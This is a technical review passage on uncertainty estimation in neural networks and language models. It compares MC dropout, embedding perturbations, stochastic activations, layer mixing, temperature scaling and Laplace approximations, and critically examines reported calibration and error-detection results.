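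### More passes, but no calibration scores

Chun, Park and colleagues (*Evidential Transformation Network*, 2026) used more noise (a rate of 0.1 in the LoRA dropout layers) and more passes (T = 20). They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on OpenBookQA and on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from school exams. They don't report ECE or negative log-likelihood (NLL) for these models, and Wang and colleagues don't report NLL either. The table shows accuracy and error-detection AUROC, using the highest predicted probability as the confidence, with 95% intervals over three seeds.

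| Model and task | Accuracy, deterministic | Accuracy, MC dropout | AUROC, deterministic | AUROC, MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, RACE | 0.895 ± 0.001 | 0.897 ± 0.000 | 0.876 ± 0.004 | 0.871 ± 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1, OpenBookQA | 0.871 ± 0.002 | 0.864 ± 0.002 | 0.819 ± 0.009 | 0.830 ± 0.002 |
| Gemma 2, RACE | 0.888 ± 0.002 | 0.894 ± 0.004 | 0.894 ± 0.003 | 0.905 ± 0.004 |
| Gemma 2, OpenBookQA | 0.889 ± 0.006 | 0.896 ± 0.005 | 0.814 ± 0.002 | 0.818 ± 0.018 |

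Most of the differences are about as large as the intervals. The clearest exceptions are a gain in AUROC for Gemma on RACE and a loss of accuracy for Llama on OpenBookQA. Even these may not hold for other questions, because the intervals don't include the uncertainty from a limited test set. OpenBookQA has only 500 test questions, so an accuracy of 0.87 has a standard error of 0.015.

Chun and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty could separate the questions in these two datasets from unfamiliar MMLU questions. The mutual information between passes did this less well than the confidence of the mean prediction in all four cases. For Llama fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, the AUROC was 0.696 for mutual information and 0.820 for the confidence of the mean prediction. The confidence of the deterministic pass did slightly better than the latter, at 0.835, so the 20 passes gave no advantage in this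 case.

Two earlier methods, Laplace-LoRA and BLoB, also treat the LoRA matrices as uncertain, but they fit a distribution to the weights instead of using dropout. The MC dropout results in this section all come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect in the best current open models is unknown.

### Noise inside the network or sampled answers?

Many people instead measure an LLM's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, distinguish the stages at which randomness can enter. The input and the weights determine a probability for every possible next token, and a decoding procedure then chooses one. Dropout changes the probabilities. Sampling at a non-zero temperature leaves the model's prediction for any given text unchanged and only makes the choice random.

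Suppose a model answers a question with a single letter, giving "B" a probability of 0.7 and "C" 0.3. If it answers ten times at a sampling temperature of 1, it will choose "B" about seven times. The share of "B" answers estimates the 0.7 probability with a standard error of 0.14, although one deterministic pass gives the exact value. The agreement between answers also depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the model would choose "B" 84% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero, that share would approach 100%.

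Stochastic passes can add information in this case because their spread shows how much the 0.7 depends on which units are active. Sampling letters from the deterministic prediction can't show this.

For long answers, sampling several responses is more useful than running noisy passes over one finished answer. Each sampled token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so two samples can follow different lines of reasoning. If eight out of ten samples reach the same final answer, that share estimates the answer's total probability over all the ways the model could reach it, which a single pass can't calculate. Noisy passes can show which parts of the finished answer are sensitive to the noise, but not what else the model might have written. Sampling also works without access to the model's weights.

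Neither method reveals a mistake that the model makes every time, such as a wrong date that it has learned for a battle.

Ou and colleagues compared 21 ways of estimating uncertainty in five LLMs on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Deg and EigV, two methods that measure how similar the sampled answers are, did best overall. How well each method worked depended on the task and on whether the model wrote out its reasoning.

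### Four newer sources of noise

Many LLMs lack dropout layers, so researchers have tried other ways to make their predictions vary. Only one of the four methods below needs a different kind of pretraining.

| Source of noise | What has to be trained | Computation at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout in the LoRA matrices | The LoRA matrices, normally with dropout | T full passes |
| Noise on the token embeddings | Nothing | 20 passes over a finished answer, or one forward and one backward pass |
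| Random activation functions | The LLM itself, with random activations in pretraining | One full generation per answer |
| Random mixtures of upper layers | A small added model that scores whole answers | Little more than one ordinary pass |

Doyle's BayesLoRA applies MC dropout only to the LoRA adapter matrices. A program can use the mean and variance across passes to decide whether to accept the prediction, ask for more information or pass the case to a human.

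Doyle argues that this variance should be larger on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data. Without the usual rescaling, the paper gives the variance of an adapter's output as

p(1−p) ‖BAx‖²

This is the total variance when dropout removes some of the r entries of Ax, provided the columns of B are orthogonal. The variance grows with the size of the adapter's output, but the formula doesn't show that this output is larger for unfamiliar inputs. Fine-tuning shapes A and B to respond to the training data, so familiar inputs could just as well produce the larger output.

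Doyle also points out that the adapter adds no variance when BAx is zero, however unusual the input is. On average, a random direction has only r/d of its squared length in the r dimensions to which the adapter responds, or 0.2% when r = 8 and d = 4,096. If dropout acts on x before it reaches A, as in the PEFT software library that Doyle used, the adapter can still add variance in such cases, because removing part of x can make its output non-zero.

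The experiment used DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, rather than an LLM. Doyle fine-tuned it on a tenth of the film-review dataset SST-2, with r = 64 and a dropout rate of 0.15, and ran 20 passes on five example sentences. These are the results for four of them.

| Sentence | Mean probability of "positive" | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic film review from the training data | 0.979 | 0.00000 |
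| Lukewarm film review | 0.839 | 0.00038 |
| Sentence about company earnings | 0.215 | 0.00124 |
| Nonsense words | 0.231 | 0.00032 |

Doyle takes the higher variances as a sign that the adapter detects unfamiliar text. But the sigmoid is flatter near 0.979 than near 0.231, so the same noise in the logit produces about 75 times less variance in the probability near 0.979. Dividing by the square of the sigmoid's slope gives a logit variance of about 0.010 for the nonsense sentence. The variance reported for the enthusiastic review is rounded, so its logit variance could be anything up to 0.012. The nonsense sentence may therefore have had no more noise in its logit than the familiar review.

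On held-out reviews, the correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.376, so predictions with higher variance tended to be wrong more often. Doyle does not compare this with the confidence of a deterministic pass, which might have predicted errors as well. Doyle also describes the ECE as "effectively zero", but does not report its value or the ECE of the deterministic model.

In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) add noise to the token embeddings to look for places in a written answer where the model's reasoning is unstable. The method needs access to the embeddings but no training.

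1. Let the model write its answer as usual.
2. Add a small amount of Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001, to the embeddings of all tokens in the question and the answer.
3. Run the model over the whole text and record the log-probability of each token in the original answer.
4. Repeat this 20 times with new noise. The variance of a token's log-probability is its score, and the highest score in a sentence is the score of that reasoning step.

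A second version chooses the disturbance deliberately. It calculates how the log-probability of the whole answer depends on each embedding, moves every number in the embeddings slightly in the direction that makes the answer less likely, and records how much each token's log-probability falls. This takes one backward and one forward pass.

One example shows why measuring how noise changes a token's probability can work better than looking for tokens with a low probability. In a puzzle about football players swapping positions, the model began its final sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252. The alternatives "After" and "Now" would have led to the same answer, and noise barely changed the probability of "At", to 0.248. Earlier, the model had wrongly placed a player in the "left" position, with a probability of 0.773. Noise reduced this to 0.696 and raised the probability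 of the correct word, "right", from 0.222 to 0.295.

Wen and colleagues collected 300 flawed answers to mathematics problems and 300 to logic problems from each of three models. They used another LLM, GPT-5.6, to mark the first wrong step in each answer, and people who checked 180 answers agreed with it 94% of the time. They then measured how often the marked step was among the 10% of steps with the highest scores.

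| Method | Share of first wrong steps found, across models and subjects |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the token probabilities | 13–25% |
| Noise on the weights | 25–29% |
| Random noise on the embeddings | 28–40% |
| Deliberate disturbance of the embeddings | 34–45% |

The deliberate disturbance also did best on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with two newer models. It found 32% of the first wrong steps for gpt-oss-20b and 36% for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 23% and 30% for the best method without embedding noise. These figures come from 100 answers per model, so the advantage for Qwen could be due to chance.

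The disturbances added little computation. Llama 3.1 8B took an average of 12.8 seconds to write an answer. The 20 random disturbances took another 0.9 seconds, and the deliberate disturbance took 0.28 seconds and about 3 GB of extra memory. Sampling ten complete answers one after another would have taken about two minutes.

Embedding noise did much worse at finding false claims in biographies written by the models. Its AUROC was 0.58 to 0.68, against 0.78 to 0.89 for a method that compares several sampled answers. This may be because a false fact doesn't depend much on the preceding text, so disturbing that text has little effect on it. Wen and colleagues also warn that the scores only rank steps within an answer. They aren't probabilities of error, so the experiments provide no evidence about calibration.

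**Random activation functions.** An activation function computes a unit's output from its input x. *Stochastic activations* (Lomeli, Douze and colleagues, 2025) chooses randomly between two activation functions when x is negative. It uses SiLU, which returns xσ(x), with probability p, and otherwise ReLU, which returns zero. For x = −1, SiLU gives −0.27 and ReLU gives 0. The two functions differ by at most 0.28 for negative inputs, so switching between them disturbs the network less than removing a unit with a large output.

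However, the model has to learn to work with this randomness in pretraining. Lomeli and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on 47 and 80 billion tokens. With random activations (p = 0.5) in both training and testing, the smaller model had a loss of 2.143 on new text, close to the 2.122 of an ordinary SiLU model. The loss rose to 2.530 when they tested the same model with ReLU alone for negative inputs, so even similar activation functions are not interchangeable in a finished network.

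The researchers used the randomness to generate several answers to each question, then kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. This did better than ordinary temperature sampling on one set of general-knowledge questions and worse on another. With a single answer per question, the average benchmark score was about 0.01 lower than with SiLU for both model sizes. They didn't average the predictions or measure calibration, so the method's value for estimating uncertainty is untested.

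The last method, from *FLUE* (Gao, Gong and colleagues), uses random mixtures of layers instead of repeated passes. It relies on the fact that neighbouring upper layers of an LLM often represent a token in similar ways.

1. Run the model once and keep the internal representation of each token from every layer.
2. Select a range of upper layers whose representations are similar, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75.
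3. Convert these representations into scores for the possible next tokens, and mix the layers' scores using random weights that add up to one.
4. Repeat the mixing, for example ten times, and calculate the token's uncertainty from the results.
5. Use a small added model to turn the uncertainties of all the tokens into one score for the answer.

Gao and colleagues present this as an approximation to MC dropout. Their proof applies in the limit where the selected layers become identical and the random weights become equal, but every mixture is then the same and the spread disappears. The proof's last step compares only the averages of the two kinds of samples, so it doesn't show that their spread would match.

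The FLUE paper tested the method on five question sets with eight LLMs, without fine-tuning the models for the tasks, and measured how well uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones. Averaged over the models, FLUE had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, on three of the five sets. But with Llama 3.1 8B, one of the newest models tested, FLUE did worse than semantic entropy on all five sets, with an average AUROC of 0.64 compared with 0.81.

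FLUE's main advantage is speed. With Llama 2 7B on one set of questions, it took 15 minutes, while semantic entropy with ten sampled answers took 76. Calibration was poor, at least when Gao and colleagues treated a model's internal values as hidden and used a second model to estimate its uncertainty. The ECE in that setting was between 0.25 and 0.42, though this was usually lower than the ECE from asking the model to state its own confidence.

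## Does the uncertainty point to the mistakes?

Uncertainty is usually higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones, but the confidence of one deterministic pass already captures most of this difference. In experiments that include this confidence as a baseline, repeated passes typically separate wrong predictions from correct ones only slightly better, or no better. The largest gains are in fine-tuned transformers with dropout in every layer.

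### Measuring the ranking

Suppose the review classifier labels eight reviews and gets two wrong. The table sorts them by confidence and shows the effect of temperature scaling with τ = 2.

| Review | Confidence | Confidence with τ = 2 | Label | Error rate if the firm accepts this review and all those above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | right | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | right | 0 |
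| 3 | 0.95 | 0.81 | wrong | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.75 | right | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.70 | right | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.67 | right | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.60 | right | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.55 | wrong | 0.25 |

The error-detection AUROC compares each mistake with each correct prediction, which makes 12 pairs here. The prediction for review 8 has lower confidence than all six correct predictions, and the one for review 3 has lower confidence than two of them, so the AUROC is 8/12, or 0.67. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used the highest softmax probability as the score for this comparison, and that score remains the usual baseline.

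The last column gives the error rate among accepted predictions, which *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) calls the selective risk, as coverage (the share accepted) rises from 1/8 to 1. These values form the risk–coverage curve, and their average, 0.168, is the area under it. Accepting predictions in random order would give 0.25 on average, and the best possible order would give 0.049.

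The area under the risk-coverage curve also falls when a classifier simply becomes more accurate. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses the curve's shape, rather than its height, as evidence about the uncertainty. When the uncertainty ranks predictions well, risk rises steadily as coverage grows.

Rank correlation is the correlation between the ranks of the uncertainties and the ranks of the errors. In the example, it is 0.25. It depends heavily on how common mistakes are. If 2% of the predictions are wrong, even a perfect ranking has a rank correlation of only 0.24.

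Some papers correlate uncertainty with the loss instead, which favours confidence and entropy. In a two-class problem, the loss on a correct prediction is −log(confidence), so entropy and loss rank correct predictions in the same order. *Effective Resistance and Graph Neural Network Reliability in Tissue-Specific Interactomes* (2026) tested networks on maps of protein interactions and found a rank correlation with the loss of 0.84 to 0.89 for entropy, but only 0.30 to 0.53 for dropout variance. The shared ordering may explain part of this difference.

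Temperature scaling improves calibration in the example without changing any of these measures. The accuracy stays at 0.75, and the average confidence falls from 0.85 to 0.73. With all eight reviews in one bin, the expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.096 to 0.016. The order of the reviews stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.67 and review 3 is still the third most trusted prediction.

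### When the spread can add something

A second score can help only if it flags confident mistakes such as review 3. If the passes' predictions for that review varied enough to rank it between reviews 5 and 6, the AUROC would rise to 0.83.

However, the spread partly repeats the confidence. If noise gives the logit a small variance s², the variance of the probability p is approximately

variance ≈ [p(1−p)]² s²

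With s = 0.5, the variance is 0.0144 at p = 0.6, 0.0020 at p = 0.9 and 0.00002 at p = 0.99. If s were the same for every input, ranking by variance would give the same order as ranking by confidence. The variance adds information only if s tends to be larger for mistakes than for correct predictions made with the same confidence.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, make a similar argument about changes of label. Let γ be the gap between the two highest logits in an undisturbed run, and let Δ be the change in the logits when something disturbs the run. The label can change only if

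γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

The undisturbed run already gives γ, so a change of label can add information only through the size of Δ. The proof uses only the two sets of logits, so it also applies to dropout.

Kalita and Singh perturbed the images instead of the network, using small rotations, blur, noise and similar changes. Among predictions with a similar γ, the size of Δ predicted mistakes with an AUROC of only 0.515. On clean images, their consistency score was worse than plain confidence at detecting mistakes in every model family. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, even though it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

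Consistency was more useful when confidence was misleading. It did better than γ on images with added noise, and it separated deliberately manipulated images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for confidence. These results may not carry over exactly to dropout, but they suggest that a benefit is more likely on unusual inputs than on ordinary test data.

### An experiment with political deepfakes

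Gardoș tested calibration and error detection on political images, using a keyword search to draw 2,000 real and 2,000 AI-generated images from a public collection. Gardoș split them at random into 2,800 for training, 600 for validation and 600 for testing, then fine-tuned two pretrained image networks, EfficientNet-B4 and ResNet-18. The ensemble had five separately trained networks.

| Network | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | NLL |
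|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | Deterministic pass | 0.970 | 0.067 | 0.0114 | 0.075 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | One stochastic pass | 0.987 | 0.055 | 0.0125 | 0.078 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | MC dropout, T = 20 | 0.965 | 0.072 | 0.0135 | 0.082 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Temperature scaling | 0.970 | 0.148 | 0.0277 | 0.166 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Ensemble of five | 0.985 | 0.064 | 0.0121 | 0.080 |
| ResNet-18 | Deterministic pass | 0.930 | 0.138 | 0.0411 | 0.181 |
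| ResNet-18 | One stochastic pass | 0.953 | 0.090 | 0.0454 | 0.192 |
| ResNet-18 | MC dropout, T = 20 | 0.927 | 0.139 | 0.0427 | 0.185 |
| ResNet-18 | Temperature scaling | 0.930 | 0.255 | 0.0810 | 0.320 |
| ResNet-18 | Ensemble of five | 0.947 | 0.115 | 0.0451 | 0.194 |

For both networks, averaging 20 passes gave slightly worse results on every score than the deterministic pass. A single stochastic pass had the lowest ECE, and Gardoș concludes from this that better calibration doesn't require averaging. But the single stochastic pass had a worse Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL) than the deterministic pass.

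A simpler explanation for the low ECE is that the networks were underconfident. Overconfident bins can add at most the error rate to the ECE, and the error rate was 0.03 for EfficientNet and 0.07 for ResNet. Both networks had an ECE about twice their error rate, so underconfidence must have caused much of it. A single noisy pass is on average more confident than the mean of many passes, which can bring an underconfident network closer to calibration even though its predictions are no better.

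The temperature scaling results probably contain a mistake. The method chose τ to minimise NLL on the validation images and could have kept τ = 1, yet the test NLL rose by a factor of 2.2 for EfficientNet and 1.8 for ResNet. The ECE rose too far above the error rate for overconfidence to explain it, so scaling must have made the underconfident predictions even less confident. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), by contrast, the fitted temperature for underconfident brain-scan classifiers was below 1, as it should be, and largely corrected the miscalibration.

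A mismatch between the validation and test images could also raise the test NLL, but this is unlikely after a random split. It is more plausible that there was a fault in the fitting or in the code that applied τ. In a separate test with compressed images, temperature scaling changed the accuracy, which it can't do if the code is correct.

Gardoș also varied the number of passes.

| T | EfficientNet accuracy | EfficientNet ECE | EfficientNet Brier | ResNet accuracy | ResNet ECE | ResNet Brier |
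|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.044 | 0.0177 | 0.953 | 0.089 | 0.0478 |
| 5 | 0.977 | 0.064 | 0.0142 | 0.962 | 0.110 | 0.0398 |
| 10 | 0.985 | 0.060 | 0.0122 | 0.952 | 0.113 | 0.0408 |
| 20 | 0.982 | 0.059 | 0.0122 | 0.948 | 0.115 | 0.0423 |
| 50 | 0.987 | 0.060 | 0.0118 | 0.947 | 0.128 | 0.0419 |

The Brier scores improved mainly in the first five to ten passes, as the 1/T rule predicts. ECE got worse with more passes, as expected when averaging the predictions of an underconfident network.

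The two tables give different results for T = 20. ResNet's ECE is 0.139 in one and 0.115 in the other, and the number of images it classifies correctly differs by 13. For EfficientNet, that number differs by 10. These gaps are much larger than those between MC dropout and the deterministic pass in the first table. The main results come from one seed, and the single stochastic pass is one random draw, so small differences between the methods mean little. Gardoș reports similar trends with two more seeds.

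Other results raise doubts about the set-up. In a comparison of image sizes and scaling, the same settings as in the main experiment gave an ECE of 0.017 for EfficientNet and 0.026 for ResNet, about a quarter and a fifth of the values in the main experiment. The passes still varied when the dropout rate was zero, so dropout wasn't the only source of noise. The standard ResNet-18 has no dropout layers, and the paper doesn't explain where the dropout came from.

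Temperature scaling and averaging both worked much better on images from generators that were not in the training data. EfficientNet's ECE was 0.108 for the deterministic pass, 0.062 for 20 passes and 0.055 for temperature scaling. ResNet's values were 0.145, 0.082 and 0.080. The deterministic ECE was again above the error rate, so the networks can't have been purely overconfident, and it is unclear why softening the predictions helped.

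### Error detection in the same experiment

The uncertainty scores separated right from wrong predictions almost perfectly.

| Score | EfficientNet AUROC | ResNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the mean prediction, T = 20 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Variance between passes, T = 20 | 0.9995 | 0.997 |
| Variance between the ensemble's members | 0.989 | 0.884 |

Gardoș doesn't report the AUROC of the deterministic confidence, but other figures nearly determine it. The deterministic EfficientNet called 7 real images fake and 11 fake images real. In each of the 77 pairs made from these two groups, the real image has the higher probability of being fake, so the pair is in the wrong order. The network's ordinary ROC-AUC, the share of all 90,000 real–fake pairs in the right order, was 0.9991, so at most eight other pairs are in the wrong order.

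Among images with the same predicted label, the deterministic confidence therefore ranked mistakes below correct predictions with an AUROC of at least 0.998. The same calculation gives about 0.993 for ResNet. Twenty passes could hardly improve on this, so the high values in the table don't show that the spread across passes adds anything.

EfficientNet's AUROC of 1.000 is also suspiciously good. The model made 21 mistakes, so this score means that its 21 least confident predictions were all wrong and the other 579 were all right. Predictions with confidence close to 50% should be right about half the time, and at that rate the chance of all 21 being wrong is about one in two million.

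To test whether variance adds information beyond confidence, Gardoș sorted images into four bands by their mean probability of being fake, then compared the error rates of high- and low-variance images within each band. The table gives the difference between the high- and low-variance halves and between the top and bottom 20%.

| Mean probability of "fake" | EfficientNet, halves | EfficientNet, top and bottom 20% | ResNet, halves | ResNet, top and bottom 20% |
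|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55–0.65 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| 0.65–0.75 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 0.75–0.85 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| 0.85–0.95 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.033 |

Gardoș concludes that the spread separates errors from correct predictions only in some comparisons in the highest band. This doesn't match the reported intervals, which exclude zero for every comparison in that band and for two EfficientNet comparisons in the band below.

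Comparing predictions of similar confidence is the right test, but these numbers can't come from 600 images. A difference of 0.006 between two groups of equal size requires more than 150 images in each. If each group is 20% of a band, the band must hold more than 750 images, but ResNet gave only 306 images a probability above 0.5. The results also conflict with EfficientNet's perfect AUROC, which would allow at most one band to contain both right and wrong predictions. So the experiment doesn't show whether the spread is useful for confident predictions.

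### Fine-tuned transformers

Older experiments with text classifiers do include the deterministic baseline. In *How Certain is Your Transformer?*, Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned ELECTRA, a relative of BERT with 110 million parameters, on SST-2 (film reviews), MRPC (judging whether two sentences mean the same) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). They used 20 passes with a dropout rate of 0.1 and averaged the results over three fine-tuning runs with five sets of passes each. The first row gives the baseline AUROC, and the other rows give the change from it.

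| Score | Layers with dropout | SST-2 | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic confidence | none | 0.797 | 0.786 | 0.787 |
| Confidence of the mean prediction | last | −0.001 | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| Variance | last | −0.019 | −0.030 | −0.014 |
| Mutual information | last | −0.050 | −0.056 | −0.039 |
| Confidence of the mean prediction | all | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.032 |
| Variance | all | +0.047 | +0.072 | +0.029 |
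| Mutual information | all | +0.052 | +0.075 | +0.028 |

Dropout in all layers improved the ranking on every task. But more than half of the gain on SST-2 and MRPC, and all of it on CoLA, came from the confidence of the mean prediction. The spread added at most about 0.02 to the gain from confidence. DistilBERT, a smaller model, gained between 0.006 and 0.024.

Dropout in the last layer made the ranking worse, probably because the noise in the logit was similar for every input. If so, the variance gives the same ranking as the confidence, except for sampling error. The ranking by mutual information gets worse by more because mutual information is approximately p(1−p)s²/2, which changes less with confidence than the variance does, so the same sampling error changes the order more.

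On the SST-2 validation set, twenty passes through the whole model took 65.5 seconds, last-layer dropout took 3.2 seconds, and one deterministic pass took 3.1 seconds. Applied to the last layer, Tsymbalov and colleagues' method of choosing diverse units raised the AUROC of the averaged confidence by 0.032 on SST-2, but not on the other two tasks.

The validation sets are small. MRPC's has 408 sentence pairs, so a classifier with 88% accuracy makes about 50 mistakes, and an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04. The difference between two scores on the same mistakes has a smaller standard error, and the gains appeared on all three tasks, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

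Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, found similar gains in the area under the risk–coverage curve. They fine-tuned ELECTRA with six seeds and added a task in which the model marks names in sentences. Lower areas are better, but they are sums rather than averages, so they are comparable only within a column.

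| Score | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA | Names, whole sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic confidence | 22.3 | 17.9 | 49.5 | 18.8 |
| MC dropout, confidence of the mean | 14.4 | 14.0 | 43.0 | 15.8 |
| MC dropout, variance | 14.0 | 12.9 | 44.4 | 16.1 |
| Deep ensemble, confidence of the mean | 13.0 | 12.1 | 43.7 | 13.9 |

MC dropout improved the area on all four tasks and came close to the ensemble on the first three. Again, nearly all the gain came from using the confidence of the mean prediction. Using the variance instead helped on two tasks and hurt on two. The MRPC baseline varied a lot between seeds (standard deviation 8.1). When the researchers scored each word separately in the name task, MC dropout did no better than the deterministic confidence.

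Vazhentsev and colleagues also calculated how much human review would improve accuracy on MRPC. Accuracy was 88.4% without review. Having a person correctly relabel a random 20% of the pairs would raise it to 90.7%. Choosing the 20% by deterministic confidence would raise it to about 94.7%, and choosing them by MC dropout would raise it to 96.0%. The last figure is for a model trained with an extra penalty on confident mistakes, so the repeated passes may not account for all of the 1.3-point gain over deterministic confidence.

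These classifiers were trained on small datasets, including 2% or 10% of SST-2. Results for other fine-tuned models are weaker. Averaging barely changed the ranking of mistakes in the BERT experiments in *UAT-LITE* or in the large language models that Chun and colleagues tested.

### Medical classifiers

*Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether the spread adds information beyond deterministic confidence. The team fine-tuned DINOv2, a pretrained image transformer with 21 million parameters, on 137,593 chest X-rays to detect eight findings, such as fluid around a lung. They ran 30 passes with a dropout rate of 0.1 throughout the network.

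Confidence alone detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.74. Adding the standard deviation between passes raised the AUROC by 0.023 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.033). This is good evidence that the standard deviation contained some information that confidence did not, but the gain is small for 30 extra passes. All the images also came from one institution.

The researchers then gave the predictions to an AI agent that could accept a finding or ask for further checks. On findings with a large spread, the agent confidently accepted a wrong result in 8.5% of cases when given the raw numbers and in 2.7% when given a yes-or-no warning. Both versions used the dropout spread, so the improvement came from how the uncertainty was presented. A warning based on confidence alone also helped the agent catch more mistakes.

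An older benchmark, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), compared several methods on six datasets and found that neither MC dropout nor ensembles consistently beat softmax confidence. The paper notes that some earlier studies took their baseline from a network trained without dropout. In such a comparison, an improvement from training with dropout can look like an improvement from the repeated passes.

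Sometimes ranking predictions by uncertainty is worse than ranking them at random. *SECURE-AI* (2026) ran 20 passes through a classifier of cough recordings. The average entropy was 0.451 for wrong predictions and 0.571 for correct ones, so the model was more certain when it was wrong. On one dataset, keeping only the most confident half of the predictions lowered accuracy by 17.8 percentage points.

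Deterministic confidence would probably have failed too, because the mean predictions were close to the deterministic ones. The classifier made the same false alarms in nearly every pass, so there was little disagreement to detect. Before using either score to decide which cases a person should check, a developer can plot the risk–coverage curve on labelled data from where the system will run. If the error rate rises as the system accepts fewer predictions, the wrong cases are going to review.

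## How does it compare with other methods that need no further training?

Temperature scaling is usually the better first choice for anyone with even 50 to 100 labelled examples that resemble the inputs the network will see. It tends to improve calibration more than averaging stochastic passes, and it adds almost no computation. Averaging is easier to justify when there are no labels, or when the data have changed since someone fitted the temperature. But most of the favourable evidence on changed data concerns deep ensembles rather than MC dropout.

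### Corrections that use labelled data

Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it can work with few labels. For the classifier that gives every chosen label a logit of 3 (a confidence of 0.95) and is right 80% of the time, the fit sets confidence equal to accuracy on the labelled examples. With 50 examples, that accuracy has a standard error of 0.057, so the corrected confidence will be between 0.74 and 0.86 about two times in three. Both ends of that range are much closer to 0.80 than the original 0.95 is.

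Temperature scaling never changes the predicted label, but with more than two classes it can change the ranking of uncertainty scores. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) says the ranking stays the same, which is guaranteed only with two classes. Suppose one image has logits of 2, 0 and 0 for three classes, and another has 1.2, 0 and −10. Their confidences are 0.79 and 0.77. At a temperature of τ = 2, they become 0.58 and 0.64, so the second image now has the higher confidence. The order reverses because raising τ shifts probability to two other classes in the first image, while only one other class gains much in the second.

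Isotonic regression is more flexible, because it fits a step function instead of a single number. It sorts the labelled predictions by confidence and merges neighbouring groups wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises. In the earlier example of eight reviews, the predictions with confidences of 0.60 and 0.95 were wrong and the other six were right. The wrong prediction at 0.95 comes just above four right ones, so the method merges these five and gives them their shared accuracy:

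- a confidence of 0.60 becomes 0
- confidences from 0.70 to 0.95 become 0.80
- confidences of 0.98 and 0.99 become 1

Eight labels are too few, because the next mistake at a confidence of 0.99 would have a corrected probability of zero for the true class, and so an infinite negative log-likelihood (NLL). The method also gives the five merged reviews the same confidence, so they can no longer be ranked against each other. With more than two classes, the usual approach fits one function per class and rescales the results to sum to one, which can change the predicted label.

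Calibration methods that fit many parameters work best with plenty of labeled data. Rahaman and Thiery tried two of them, vector and matrix scaling, on validation sets as small as 50 images. Both overfitted the validation images and had no significant advantage over temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter.

The temperature can also vary between inputs, as the softening from averaging does. Chun and colleagues trained a small added network that takes the main model's last hidden state and produces a range of possible scaling factors for that input. The main model still runs only once, and its predicted label doesn't change. They measured how well each method ranked correct predictions above incorrect ones, using the area under the precision–recall curve with correct predictions as positives. For Llama 3.1 8B, the added network scored 0.976 on RACE, against 0.969 for MC dropout,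 and both scored 0.972 on OpenBookQA. On these two datasets, the learned scaling factor ranked predictions about as well as repeated passes or slightly better, with much less computation, though it needs labelled data and some training.

### A Laplace approximation fitted after training

A Laplace approximation estimates how uncertain the trained weights are from the shape of the training loss around them. If a small change in a weight raises the loss steeply, the data determine that weight well. If the loss hardly changes, many other values would fit the data almost as well. The method treats the loss near its minimum as quadratic, which gives a Gaussian distribution for the weights:

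weights ~ Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹

Here θ* stands for the trained weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, including any penalty on large weights.

The simplest version covers only the last layer. In a two-class problem with a single weight, each training example adds h²p(1−p) to H, where h is the input to the layer and p is the predicted probability. If 100 reviews each have h = 1 and p = 0.9, together they add 9 to H. A prior with variance 1 adds 1 more, so the weight's variance is 1/10. With 1,000 such reviews, it would be 1/91. The uncertainty therefore shrinks as data accumulate, while the spread from a fixed dropout rate doesn't necessarily shrink.

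For a new input with last-layer features h, the logit has variance

s² = hᵀ H⁻¹ h

This value goes into the formula σ(z/√(1 + πs²/8)), so the prediction takes one forward pass and no sampling. Like last-layer dropout, this version can't detect mistakes in earlier layers.

Laplace-LoRA extends the method to adapters throughout a language model. An adapter matrix A with r = 8 and d = 4,096 has 32,768 entries, so its H has more than a billion entries. Laplace-LoRA replaces H with a product of two much smaller matrices. It also needs the gradient of each answer's logit with respect to the adapter weights, to convert uncertainty in the weights into uncertainty in the logits. It needs the training data but no held-out labels, because it can choose the prior's variance by how well the resulting model explains the training data.

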